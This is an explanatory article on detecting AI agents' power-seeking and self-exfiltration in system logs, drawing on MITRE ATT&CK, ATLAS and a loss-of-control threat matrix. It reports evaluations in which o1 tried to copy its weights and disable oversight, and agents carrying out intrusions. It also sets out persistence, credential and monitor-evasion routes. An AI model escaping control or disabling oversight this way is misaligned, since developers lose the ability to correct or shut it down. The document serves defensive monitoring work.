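# Power-seeking and self-exfiltration by AI agents as observable system actions

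## What are power-seeking and self-exfiltration?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Many accounts of how people might lose control of such agents involve power-seeking and self-exfiltration. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from correction beyond what the task and its authorisation allow. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to a computer its developer does not control. Philosophers and AI researchers developed both ideas as predictions about future systems, described in terms of goals and motives, while network defenders work from records of what programs did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which gave defenders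 a practical reason to connect those records to the predictions. The evaluation group METR (2026) investigated the incident.

### A scheduled job in the log

Suppose that a coding agent is at work on a Linux machine and an entry like this one (invented and simplified) turns up in the log:

```
02:14:07   account: build      process: shell      parent: coding-agent
           event: file changed     file: scheduled jobs for "build"
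```

A log is a list of events that the operating system or an application records as they happen. A process is a running program, and its parent is the process that started it, which here is the agent. Every process runs under a user account, which determines the files it can read or change. On Linux, the root (or superuser) account can change nearly everything; administrators on Windows have similar rights. To act as an account, a person or program presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to the system. A credential works for any person or program that has it, so a log entry records which account acted but not who or what was using it.

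The file in the entry belongs to cron, the standard Linux tool for running programs at set times. Each line specifies a program and when to run it, which can be as often as once a minute. The agent has therefore arranged for a program to run later, perhaps repeatedly, whether or not anyone is using the computer.

Scheduling by an agent may be ordinary. Anthropic documents it as an everyday feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, which can check at intervals whether a software release has gone through, look after a proposed code change or return to a slow build. A session can hold up to 50 such tasks, and recurring ones expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. *Scheduled Agents*, from the documentation for another coding agent, Cline, describes jobs that survive restarts and run independently of any program the user has open. Security specialists use the word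 persistence for an arrangement that keeps access or a program alive after a restart, a logout or the end of a task, and here it is offered as a product feature.

It may also be the start of a break-in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists sixteen malicious programs, hacking groups and campaigns that used cron. The Kinsing malware used it to download and run scripts every minute, and a Linux version of GoldMax used it to restart at each reboot. Exaramel, another piece of malware, used cron when it lacked root privileges. A monitor that watches only root's activity will miss a job set up by an ordinary account.

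The entry alone doesn't show which of these readings is correct, and the published advice to defenders relies on context. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cross-Platform Detection of Cron Job Abuse for Persistence and Execution* (2025) combines records of file changes and process starts. It treats a new job as suspect when a non-root account or an unusual parent process created it and an uncommon program then runs at the scheduled times. Legitimate software installation and system administration also create scheduled jobs, so MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Job* advises defenders to look for jobs that match no known software or patch cycle.

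Both rules are harder to apply to coding agents, which install software as part of their work, often run under ordinary accounts, and may schedule a script they wrote a minute earlier, which is uncommon by definition. The agent's instructions are a better guide. A scheduled job is routine if the user asked for a nightly test run, but someone should review it before it runs if the user asked for a spelling correction on a web page. The location of the schedule is another clue. Claude Code's session tasks run only while Claude Code is running, so an agent that has this feature but writes to the machine's cron file instead has chosen a schedule that outlasts the session. That choice is observable, though the user may have wanted it.

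A startup file holds instructions that run whenever the machine boots or a user logs in, so adding a line to one has much the same effect as scheduling a job with cron. How much this matters depends on where the agent runs. A container gives a process its own set of files and a restricted view of the machine underneath. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and a container often serves as one. Network egress is traffic that leaves a machine or network. Network equipment can log its time, destination and volume even when encryption hides the content.

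### Power-seeking

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with harmless goals may still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more exact definition. It defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, that arise from problems with the system's objectives. In Carlsmith's example, a system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them because its objectives are faulty. People may suffer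 badly, but the system has not sought power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan the supply better, or resisted when humans tried to take control of the grid from it.

Power in this sense is close to having options. An agent with more options is more likely to find one that achieves its objective, and Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. Carlsmith also uses a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on Omohundro, of five aims that would serve almost any objective: self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

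Carlsmith also gives concrete examples, some of which a computer could record, such as breaking out of a contained environment, getting additional computing resources, making backup copies and resisting attempts at monitoring or shutdown. Others, such as manipulating political debate or weakening human institutions, might leave nothing in a system log beyond some ordinary-looking text. A monitor of system actions therefore covers only part of what the theorists fear, though many of the ways an AI could do the rest would involve actions that the monitor covers.

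By definition, conduct is misaligned only if it stems from the system's objectives rather than, for instance, incompetence. This is a serious problem for monitoring because logs don't record the cause. Carlsmith concedes having no rigorous way to attribute unintended behaviour to objectives rather than to other problems, and allows that one could, if necessary, stop referring to alignment and study unintended behaviour directly.

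An agent can cause damage without aiming to, as a case from July 2026 shows. Users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traced most of the cases to agents running with full access and no sandbox. He said the model tried to create a temporary home folder by redirecting the setting that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the user's folder by an "honest mistake". In a log, this could look like sabotage, but it gained the agent nothing, and on Carlsmith's terms it was a failure of competence.

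The definition at the head of this section therefore leaves out the cause. It compares what an agent gained or kept with what the task and its authorisation allowed, and a defender can hold records of both. The drawback is that the definition covers an agent that borrows a colleague's credential merely to finish its assignment sooner as well as one that is preparing to escape. This is acceptable for deciding what to review, since the borrowed credential needs revoking either way.

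### Self-exfiltration

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, asked whether a model could "steal" its own weights and copy them to an outside server beyond its owner's control. He proposed this as the key question for judging the risk from misaligned models. The weights matter because anyone who has them can run the model.

In Leike's essay, a developer controls a model if the developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. Leike's rule of thumb for the near future is whether the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the developer can appeal to whoever administers the machines, but they may not answer, and the developer can never be sure of having found every copy. Leike judged exfiltration likely impossible to reverse, whereas an administrator can quickly delete a suspicious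 cron job.

Leike distinguished a model's ability to exfiltrate itself from its willingness to try. A model with the ability might never try, but whether it would depends on its alignment, and once it has the ability, the developer bears the burden of proof on that question. A person inside or outside the company could also instruct the model to exfiltrate itself, and the file transfer might look the same in the log as one the model initiated on its own.

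The essay names three ways a model could exfiltrate itself: persuading an employee to copy the weights, tricking an employee through social engineering, and exploiting security flaws in the systems that run the model. In the first two, an employee copies the weights. The log would then show an employee's account taking an action that the employee may well have been authorized to take, and a monitor that tracks only the agent's own processes would record only a conversation.

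By the end of 2024, developers were testing whether models would attempt such actions. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, as excerpted by Willison, describes a test in which the model found memos, supposedly from its developers, about its misalignment and upcoming replacement. In 2% of cases, it tried to exfiltrate what the scenario presented as its weights and overwrite the new model. In another test, o1 had reason to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down for acting on its goal, and it tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism 5% of the time. This second behaviour counts as power-seeking because the model is trying to escape correction, although it does not move any weights.

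### Rogue deployment and autonomous replication

A model can also escape oversight while its weights stay in the developer's data centre. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, by Buck Shlegeris, defines a rogue deployment as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent. In an external rogue deployment, someone or something has taken the weights out of the data centre, and the model runs on hardware the developer does not control. In an internal one, the model runs unmonitored on the developer's own machines. An agent doing AI development on a computer that holds its own weights might start a second copy of itself there, outside the monitoring that covers the first. Employees could also start an unmonitored copy, as could outside hackers who had broken in but could not get the weights out.

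Self-exfiltration and internal deployment call for different defences. Weights are large files, and Redwood Research expects that simple limits on how much data can leave the data centre might make exfiltration easy to detect. An internal deployment doesn't need to send the weights anywhere. It does need computing time, but the amount may be small. Shlegeris thinks that one hour on ten of the specialised processors that run models could allow thousands of unrestricted steps towards a longer-lasting foothold. However, the developer knows where the machines are and can, at great expense, switch them all off.

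Shlegeris also argues that an AI system of roughly human ability should need a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, each of them a chance to catch it, but may need very few to launch a rogue deployment, perhaps just a short script. A monitor designed to detect a long pattern of bad conduct may therefore receive only a handful of entries before the launch succeeds. After that, the safety measures that would have produced more entries no longer apply to the copy.

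Autonomous replication is a separate ability from self-exfiltration. A model that replicates autonomously sets up copies of itself, finds computers to run them on and keeps them running, for example by earning money to pay its cloud bills. Leike argued that these skills matter only after a model has escaped or its developer has released it. He expected them to be easier than escaping, because far more people could perform such tasks than could steal the weights from an AI company. A test in which an agent rents a server and installs a model on it is therefore weak evidence that the agent could extract its own weights from a guarded data centre. When anyone can download a model's weights, there is nothing left to exfiltrate, and the concern becomes replication.

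### From goal to log trace

"The system seeks power" is a statement about a goal, which a monitor cannot check directly because logs record events, and one event can serve many goals. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input from one that does not do so on the inputs it actually receives. Logs cover only the inputs received, so even a log that shows no misaligned power-seeking cannot establish that the system would avoid it on every possible input.

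A defender can work down from an agent's goal in steps. Any goal gives an agent reason to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. An aim leads to an action on a particular machine, and the action leaves a trace if someone has arranged to record it. The cron entry fits this pattern, as do some other cases. The aim would be to keep running after the session ends, the action is to schedule a job, and the traces are a changed file and, later, a process that starts at regular times.

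| Concern about the agent's goal | Intermediate aim | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| It avoids being shut down | Keep running after the task ends | Adds a line to a startup file | File change; a process that starts at boot or login |
| It gains unauthorised capabilities | Obtain more rights | Uses a credential the task did not supply | Login record for another account |
| It leaves the developer's control | Move the weights out | Copies very large files to an outside address | File reads; unusual volume of network egress |
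| It resists oversight | Reduce what the monitor receives | Switches off a log | Configuration change; silence where entries normally appear |

If many different goals favour the same few intermediate aims, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, a defender can watch for those aims without knowing which goal the agent has.

The table is much less reliable when read from right to left, from traces back to goals. Unusually high outbound traffic may come from a backup, and a log may stop because the disk is full. Some traces are never recorded. MITRE ATT&CK notes that the location of cron's files varies between Linux systems, so if a rule watches the wrong place, the absence of an alert is not evidence that nothing happened. Each step back towards the goal requires information from outside the log, especially about what the agent had permission to do.

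IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to read its coding agents' reasoning as well as their tool use. The monitor looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. An agent's written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of its aims, but it may not fully explain why the agent acted. The system described in March 2026 reviewed sessions after they had ended, by which time a scheduled job could already have run.

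## Which catalogues of attacker techniques apply to an AI agent?

Security teams have been cataloguing what intruders do inside computer systems for more than a decade, and their lists already include much of what an AI agent might do to gain access or escape control. The best known is ATT&CK, which the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, designed for human intruders. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. The Loss of Control Threat Matrix, which is newer and much smaller, covers attacks by the agent itself. ATT&CK is the most useful of the three for someone reading logs because it links each action to the records where it would appear. The matrix is better on an uncontrolled agent's possible goals, but much of its evidence is old.

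### How ATT&CK is built

*MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the ATT&CK catalogue to exercises on a closely watched part of MITRE's own network. One team imitated known hacking groups, another tried to detect that team, and they needed a common list of what such groups do. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month.

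In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these as the "why" and the "how" of an action. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. ATT&CK also records procedures, which are specific cases of a named group or program using a technique. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may involve only some of them.

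Most of ATT&CK's content comes from public incident reports. MITRE also uses published research on new techniques if they closely resemble what attackers commonly do. This keeps speculation out, but an action usually enters the catalogue only after someone has carried it out and others have detected and reported it. The absence of an action from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that no agent can do it.

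Since version 18, in October 2025, MITRE has attached "detection strategies" to its techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Each strategy contains one or more analytics, which are rules describing a combination of events to look for. Each analytic draws on specific kinds of record, such as file changes or process starts. Version 20 has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks.

The categories also change. In April 2026, version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). The split is useful for monitoring agents because an agent that switches off a log has damaged the defences and probably left a configuration change behind, while one that makes its activity look ordinary may have changed nothing.

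Strom and colleagues warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist. For example, ATT&CK covers a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, because intruders use it to learn about the network they have entered. Support staff also run it all the time, so Strom and colleagues would record each use without raising an alert. They make a similar point about valid accounts, which both intruders and legitimate users log in with. They also advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. A coding agent looks up network settings and logs in to accounts as part of its normal work, so a match with an ATT&CK technique is not in itself a reason for an alert.

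### The entry for scheduled jobs

The cron job from the invented log falls under ATT&CK entry T1053.003. T1053 is the technique Scheduled Task/Job, and the last three digits identify cron as one of its sub-techniques. The entry begins with a short description of how attackers use cron and a list of the systems concerned, which are Linux, macOS and ESXi (software for running many virtual computers on one machine). MITRE created the entry in December 2019 and last revised it in October 2025.

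The entry listed sixteen observed examples in August 2026 and nineteen by November, after the release of ATT&CK version 20. The additions are a ransomware program, a tool for which MITRE ATT&CK cites a report on an AI-assisted break-in at a Mexican water utility, and a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. In that campaign, the attacker directed Claude Code to gain root privileges by altering a script that cron runs. MITRE added all three without changing the entry's version number or revision date, so a security team that tracks only those would have missed the additions.

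According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, the campaign ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at another company, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and found substantial evidence that an unknown person or group had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the intrusion. ATT&CK therefore includes an example of an AI agent tampering with a scheduled job, but a human attacker had assigned the work. None of the nineteen examples describes an agent doing this on its own initiative.

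The Mexican case also shows that one technique can serve more than one tactic. An agent might add a cron job to keep running after its session ends, which is persistence. The attacker in Mexico instead used cron for privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than the account had. A monitor that labels every cron change as persistence would misclassify the attacker's use of it.

As preventive measures, MITRE suggests reviewing changes to the schedule and restricting who can use cron, through a file that lists either permitted or forbidden accounts. The restriction is particularly useful for agents, because an operator can leave the agent's account off the permitted list, and any job that later appears under that account then needs an explanation.

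The entry ends with a detection strategy, which has three analytics. The first is the rule from the previous section about ordinary accounts and unusual parent processes. The second covers jobs that a logged-in user creates to run hidden or renamed scripts. The third covers direct changes to root's schedule or to a startup script, if scripts associated with persistence or spreading to other machines run afterwards.

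MITRE ATT&CK leaves some of the settings in the first rule to the defender, including which accounts may schedule jobs and how often jobs may run. Only the organisation running the machine can choose these. For an agent, the setting for permitted accounts matters most, because it determines whether the same file change is routine or a warning sign.

### What ATLAS adds

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020) has the same structure as ATT&CK. Its July 2026 release contains sixteen tactics, fourteen of which correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model to study or attack it, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model's training data.

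MITRE (2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that users can now filter techniques by maturity, with labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized", to separate emerging threats from established ones. Such labels are less necessary in ATT&CK because nearly everything in it comes from real intrusions.

ATLAS tactics mostly describe someone attacking an AI system. Under Persistence, for example, an attacker keeps access by leaving behind poisoned training data or an altered model, which is very different from an agent scheduling a job for itself. Under Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading from one system to others, agents are described as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

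A case study that MITRE added with the security company Zenity Labs comes closer to the subject. An attacker takes control of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through text that it processes and uses it to hijack a payment, without needing to break into anyone's account. The case study's title describes Copilot as an insider, although the threat comes from outside.

Some of ATLAS's descriptions would fit an agent that is itself the source of the threat, though ATLAS is not designed to cover one. Its Exfiltration tactic includes stealing AI artefacts, which include a model's weights, so a model that copied out its own weights would fit the description. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access are general enough to apply as well. ATLAS is most useful after a suspicious action, when investigators need to know whether someone had hijacked the agent. The process and network records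 might look the same either way. The evidence of a hijacking would be in the documents, web pages and messages that the agent had read beforehand, so a defender needs to keep those too.

### The Loss of Control Threat Matrix

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, from 2026, starts from an agent that is working against its developer or operator. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK and follows such an agent from its first look around to running copies of itself on computers that nobody is monitoring. It has six tactics and 25 techniques, and each technique carries one of four labels:

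- *Full* means that agents have completed the technique from start to finish.
- *Partial* means that they have done part of it.
- *Theoretical* means that other researchers have proposed it as a possibility.
- *Proposed* means that the matrix's own author has.

| Tactic | The agent's aim | Ratings of its techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its monitors | 2 full, 2 partial |
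| Defence Evasion | Get past logs, automated safety checks or human review | 4 partial |
| Resource Acquisition | Obtain money, computers, information or human help | 1 full, 3 partial |
| Exfiltration | Move its weights or other data outside | 1 full, 1 partial |
| Replication | Run copies of itself on new machines | 3 partial, 1 theoretical |
| Persistence | Keep operating despite attempts to stop it | 2 partial, 1 theoretical, 4 proposed |

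Unlike ATT&CK's tactics, these run roughly in order of escalation, although the author allows that they can overlap or happen at the same time.

The matrix assumes that the agent is at least as capable as today's best models and is actively pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's, for whatever reason. It does not assume any particular permissions, tools or network connection, so each technique applies only where the agent has the access it would need. It also deliberately leaves open how good the developer's security is, from basic to strong enough to resist a hostile state. These assumptions make sense for a list of possibilities, but they mean that the matrix cannot show how likely an agent is to use any of these techniques on a given machine.

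The author has led cybersecurity at a growing company for several years, has no formal background in AI safety, and expects specialists to find gaps and mistakes. The author describes the matrix as incomplete and open to contributions, and cautions that its labels come mostly from controlled tests, often ones in which researchers had told the agent to perform the behavior. The labels show what agents can do under those conditions, but provide little evidence of what an agent would choose to do.

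All four "full" ratings cite the same incident, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude to search for credentials and take data from real organisations. The campaign is good evidence of ability, but humans set the objective. The "partial" rating covers a very wide range, from weight exfiltration, which models have managed against simple security, to remote control of a network of hijacked machines, at which the author reports almost no success.

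Many of the lower ratings are also out of date. Eight of the 25 techniques cite RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests of the skills an agent would need to replicate, and others rely on evaluations from 2023 and 2024. The author rates recursive replication, in which each copy can make further copies without outside help, as "theoretical" because models scored near zero on RepliBench's full version of the task. But *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 paper by Air and colleagues titled *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*.

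The assessments of hacking ability are also out of date. According to the matrix, models can exploit basic software flaws, but those researchers had tested failed at complex attacks with several stages. By June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agents carried out their multi-day hack of Hugging Face the following month.

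The paper anticipates this problem and recommends retesting with every major model release. Until someone does, a defender can treat the ratings as minimums. Newer models are unlikely to have lost a skill rated "full", and they may have improved on one rated "partial" or "theoretical", so an old low rating is not reassuring.

For log monitoring, the matrix's larger weakness is that it offers controls without detection rules. It recommends, for example, alerts on unusual commands, decoy credentials that raise an alarm when used, and limits on outgoing traffic, but it doesn't specify which records to combine or how. Its techniques don't include scheduled jobs. The closest match is shutdown resistance, and a defender who wanted to detect that would still need ATT&CK's entries on cron and related techniques.

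Unlike ATT&CK's entries, the matrix addresses who would hold the evidence. During Discovery and Defence Evasion, the agent is on machines that its developer or operator can monitor. By the time it reaches Replication and Persistence, it may be running on rented or stolen computers elsewhere, and the author points out that only the cloud companies that own those computers could see it and shut it down. The last activity recorded in the developer's own logs might be a large outgoing transfer.

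### Is an agent like a human insider?

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes TRAIT&R, a Google DeepMind framework that builds on ATT&CK and treats untrusted agents as potential insiders, like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. The Loss of Control Threat Matrix also compares agents to insiders, and if the comparison holds, it changes which parts of ATT&CK matter.

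Pistillo and colleagues make the case for it in a June 2026 memo for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Drawing on US government definitions, they reduce insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security. The definition does not require intent, so an employee who leaks a document by accident also counts. This makes it easy to apply to logs.

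Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI service, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and that agents that staff create on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Yet most of the government's insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Read strictly, these rules might require an agency to monitor an employee's account but not an agent with the same access.

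The main consequence for a monitor is that an agent usually skips Initial Access, the ATT&CK tactic that covers how an intruder first gets into a system. Companies put a lot of effort into defending this stage, watching for strange logins and attacks on public-facing servers. But an agent's operator has already given it an account, a command line and often a network connection, so there is no break-in to detect. Its first harmful action may come straight after hours of legitimate work under the same account, so the monitor has to judge whether the agent is using its access for the task it was given.

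Initial Access becomes relevant again when an agent accesses someone else's systems. OpenAI's agents had no authorised access to Hugging Face, so they were outsiders there and ordinary intrusion detection applied. The same agent can therefore appear as an insider in one organisation's logs and an intruder in another's. Initial Access is also relevant when an outsider hijacks an agent, as in the Copilot case, although the outsider then gets in through a piece of text and the login records may look normal.

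Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer make a more cautious comparison in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and argue that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They also apply to AI the usual distinction between protective measures taken before an organisation grants access, such as vetting, and those taken afterwards, such as continuous monitoring.

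They are less sure how to recognise an insider. They say many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, and specialists struggle to identify reliable early signs even in humans. With AI, it is harder still to know what to look for. They expect AI insiders to be better than humans at avoiding detection, but for now less able to do physical damage. The insider comparison is therefore much more useful for deciding what access to grant and what to record than for deciding which records are suspicious.

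Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose, which seems too strong. An operator can confine an agent to a sandbox, require approval for individual commands and, as OpenAI does, have a monitor read its written reasoning, but few employers could treat staff that way. Vetting also differs, since a developer can test a model in thousands of staged situations before giving it access to anything. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests, but note that a model that misbehaves in an artificial setting won't necessarily do so in real use.

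### Does using more techniques mean more danger?

Anthropic's analysis of human attackers suggests that a monitor would work badly if it mapped an AI agent's actions onto ATT&CK and raised the alarm when the number of techniques got high. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to identify techniques. They mapped 13,873 observed actions onto version 18 of ATT&CK and found 482 different techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics in that version.

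They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They added these parts because multiplying them, as traditional risk formulas do, gives zero whenever one part is missing. Working malware with no known victim would then count as no risk. The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

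The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. The typical account used 16 techniques. The group behind the November 2025 spying campaign used 30 and received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Technical skill correlated about as weakly with the score (0.28).

The kind of technique was more informative. Only 54 of the accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Other techniques typical of hands-on work inside a compromised network, such as extracting stored credentials, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the group overall. But attackers at every level of risk tried to evade defences. The scoring method may partly explain this pattern, because Guru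 and colleagues say that lateral movement and credential theft have some of the heaviest weights in the score.

In their view, orchestration set the spying campaign apart. The attackers had built software around Claude that let it link the stages of an attack, run commands and decide what to do next with little human involvement. Each action fitted an ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system directing the whole sequence. Anthropic is in talks with MITRE about new categories that would cut across the existing ones. A few months later, version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques involving AI but kept the number of tactics at fifteen.

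These figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught misusing a model, so the percentages do not apply to an agent acting on its own. The objection to counting techniques is probably stronger for such an agent. An honest coding agent may list files, look up network settings, log in to several accounts and schedule a job in one afternoon, and each of those actions matches an ATT&CK technique. An agent copying its weights to an outside server might need only two or three techniques. Anthropic has responded by developing detection signals for long runs of autonomous actions and for changes of direction that the AI system makes on its own. A monitor can look for both only if its logs keep each agent's actions together and in order.

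## Which actions give an agent more access or keep it running?

An AI agent normally starts a task with an account, a command line and some files, and a monitor can watch for changes from that starting point. The agent might obtain credentials or accounts that the task did not supply, gain more rights on the machine, or escape the container it runs in. It might also arrange for a program to keep running, or to start again later, after the task ends. ATT&CK lists nearly all of these actions as attacker techniques, but software developers also do most of them routinely.

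### Finding and using credentials

Programs need passwords and keys to reach databases and cloud services, and developers often leave these in files. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) covers searches for them in configuration files, source code and files where people keep their own passwords (T1552.001). On cloud machines and in containers, credentials are also stored in local settings files, and an intruder can sometimes use a credential without copying the file.

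MITRE revised the entry in September 2026. Its examples include the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to extract authentication certificates from configuration files, and TeamPCP Cloud Stealer, malware that checks more than 50 file locations for credentials. An agent that searched like this for its own purposes would be seeking access beyond its task. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* rates agents as fully able to find credentials, extract them, test them and work out which internal services accept them.

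Reading a file changes nothing on the machine, so all five rules in MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect Access to Unsecured Credential Files Across Platforms* (2025) link access to a credential file with another event. On Linux, an unusual account reads the file and a remote login attempt follows. In a container, a program reads the secrets supplied to that container and then uses the network. In the cloud, a program reads a local credential file and then takes on a role, a set of permissions that an account can hold temporarily.

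Ordinary software does the same. A web application reads its database password when it starts and then connects to the database, and developers' tools for managing cloud services routinely read the local credential file. A coding agent asked to publish a website could easily match the cloud rule. Which credential the agent read matters more, because publishing the site may require the key for the hosting account but not the key for the payroll system.

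Logs may not show an agent reading a credential file. MITRE ATT&CK's Windows rule lists records of new files, new processes and logins, none of which capture a program opening an existing file. Elastic, which sells monitoring software and publishes its detection rules, has a rule for AI tools that access cloud credentials, login keys or saved browser passwords. On Linux, the rule initially used only file-creation events because Elastic had not yet implemented access events. Where file reads aren't logged, the first visible sign that an agent has used a credential it read may be a login.

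Elastic advises investigators who get an alert from its rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* to check whether the user would expect the access, and whether the tool went through several sensitive folders in a row, which suggests harvesting. A copy of the rule on Detection.FYI, a site that collects such rules, lists code analysis and security scanning as harmless causes of an alert.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, a security company's analysis of activity on Windows machines, found that some coding agent activity looks the same as an intruder's. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* reports that the data covered seven days in June 2026. Agents doing ordinary work had decrypted saved browser passwords and listed what was in Windows' credential store. Sophos notes that coding agents respond to failures by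 trying alternative approaches, so an agent that cannot log in one way may look for another simply to finish its task. Decoy credentials make it somewhat easier to tell ordinary work from attempts to gain access, because no real task needs them, though a stuck agent might still try one to finish its task.

ATT&CK lists using a credential as a separate technique, Valid Accounts (T1078). It leaves a clearer trace, a login under an account other than the agent's own (event 4624 on Windows). According to MITRE ATLAS (2020), legitimate credentials make an intruder harder to detect and can let the intruder create more accounts. Guru and colleagues found that one form of this technique was among the most common in the highest-risk banned accounts.

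An agent's login to a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, can be legitimate, since many companies deploy software through one. If the agent runs under the developer's own account, even an improper login may not stand out, because the developer uses the same credentials every day. If the agent has its own account, the log shows when a program it started acts as someone else. The matrix also recommends issuing tokens only when a task needs them. Defenders can then compare every login with a list of the tokens issued for each task.

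### Creating and changing accounts

MITRE ATT&CK's *Create Account* (T1136, 2017) classes creating an account as a persistence technique, because an intruder with an account can return without leaving a remote-control program on the machine. A second account would also make an AI agent harder to correct, because an operator who revoked the agent's original credential would leave the other account working.

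Some accounts that attackers create are easier to spot than others. The ransomware LockBit 2.0 has created accounts with names as simple as "a". The group that attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2016 added a database login, which would not appear in a list of the machine's own users. In the cloud, an account that can reach only one or two services is less likely to attract attention.

Records of new accounts are spread across many systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Account Creation* (2021) lists event 4720 on Windows, the audit log on Linux, and the separate logs of cloud providers, Slack, Zoom and the login service Okta. If an agent opened an account on an online service, the machine it runs on might record only a network connection, so a defender would also need the service's log. The hacking group Salt Typhoon created Linux users on network equipment by changing the system's account files, so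 defenders need to watch those files as well as the standard tools for adding users.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for T1136* (2025) combines Windows event 4720, which records the creation of a user account, with the chain of processes that led to it and the user involved. The cloud version, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for T1136.003* (2025), flags accounts that are created from a suspicious address or by automation and then given more permissions. Because an agent is a form of automation, the automation criterion cannot separate its good conduct from bad. The added permissions are also weak evidence, because engineers setting up a new service commonly create an account for it and then give the account a role.

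The permissions given to a new account help show whether the task called for it. If an agent is asked to test a database, a test account that can read that database fits the request, but one that can create more accounts does not. MITRE ATT&CK advises limiting the number of accounts that can create others. Few coding tasks require permission to create accounts, and an agent without it would first have to gain more privileges, which may also leave a trace.

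An agent could also change an existing account. MITRE ATT&CK groups such changes under Account Manipulation (T1098). They include adding a credential, a role or a group membership, and registering a new device to approve logins. These changes can preserve access, increase it or do both. In some cloud systems, an account with enough permissions can reset other administrators' passwords. No new name appears in the list of users, so a defender who reviews only that list will miss the change. The evidence is in records of role and group changes, such as the entry Microsoft Azure makes when someone adds a member to a role. Those records also include many routine changes, made as people join teams and projects need access to new storage.

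### Gaining more rights on a machine

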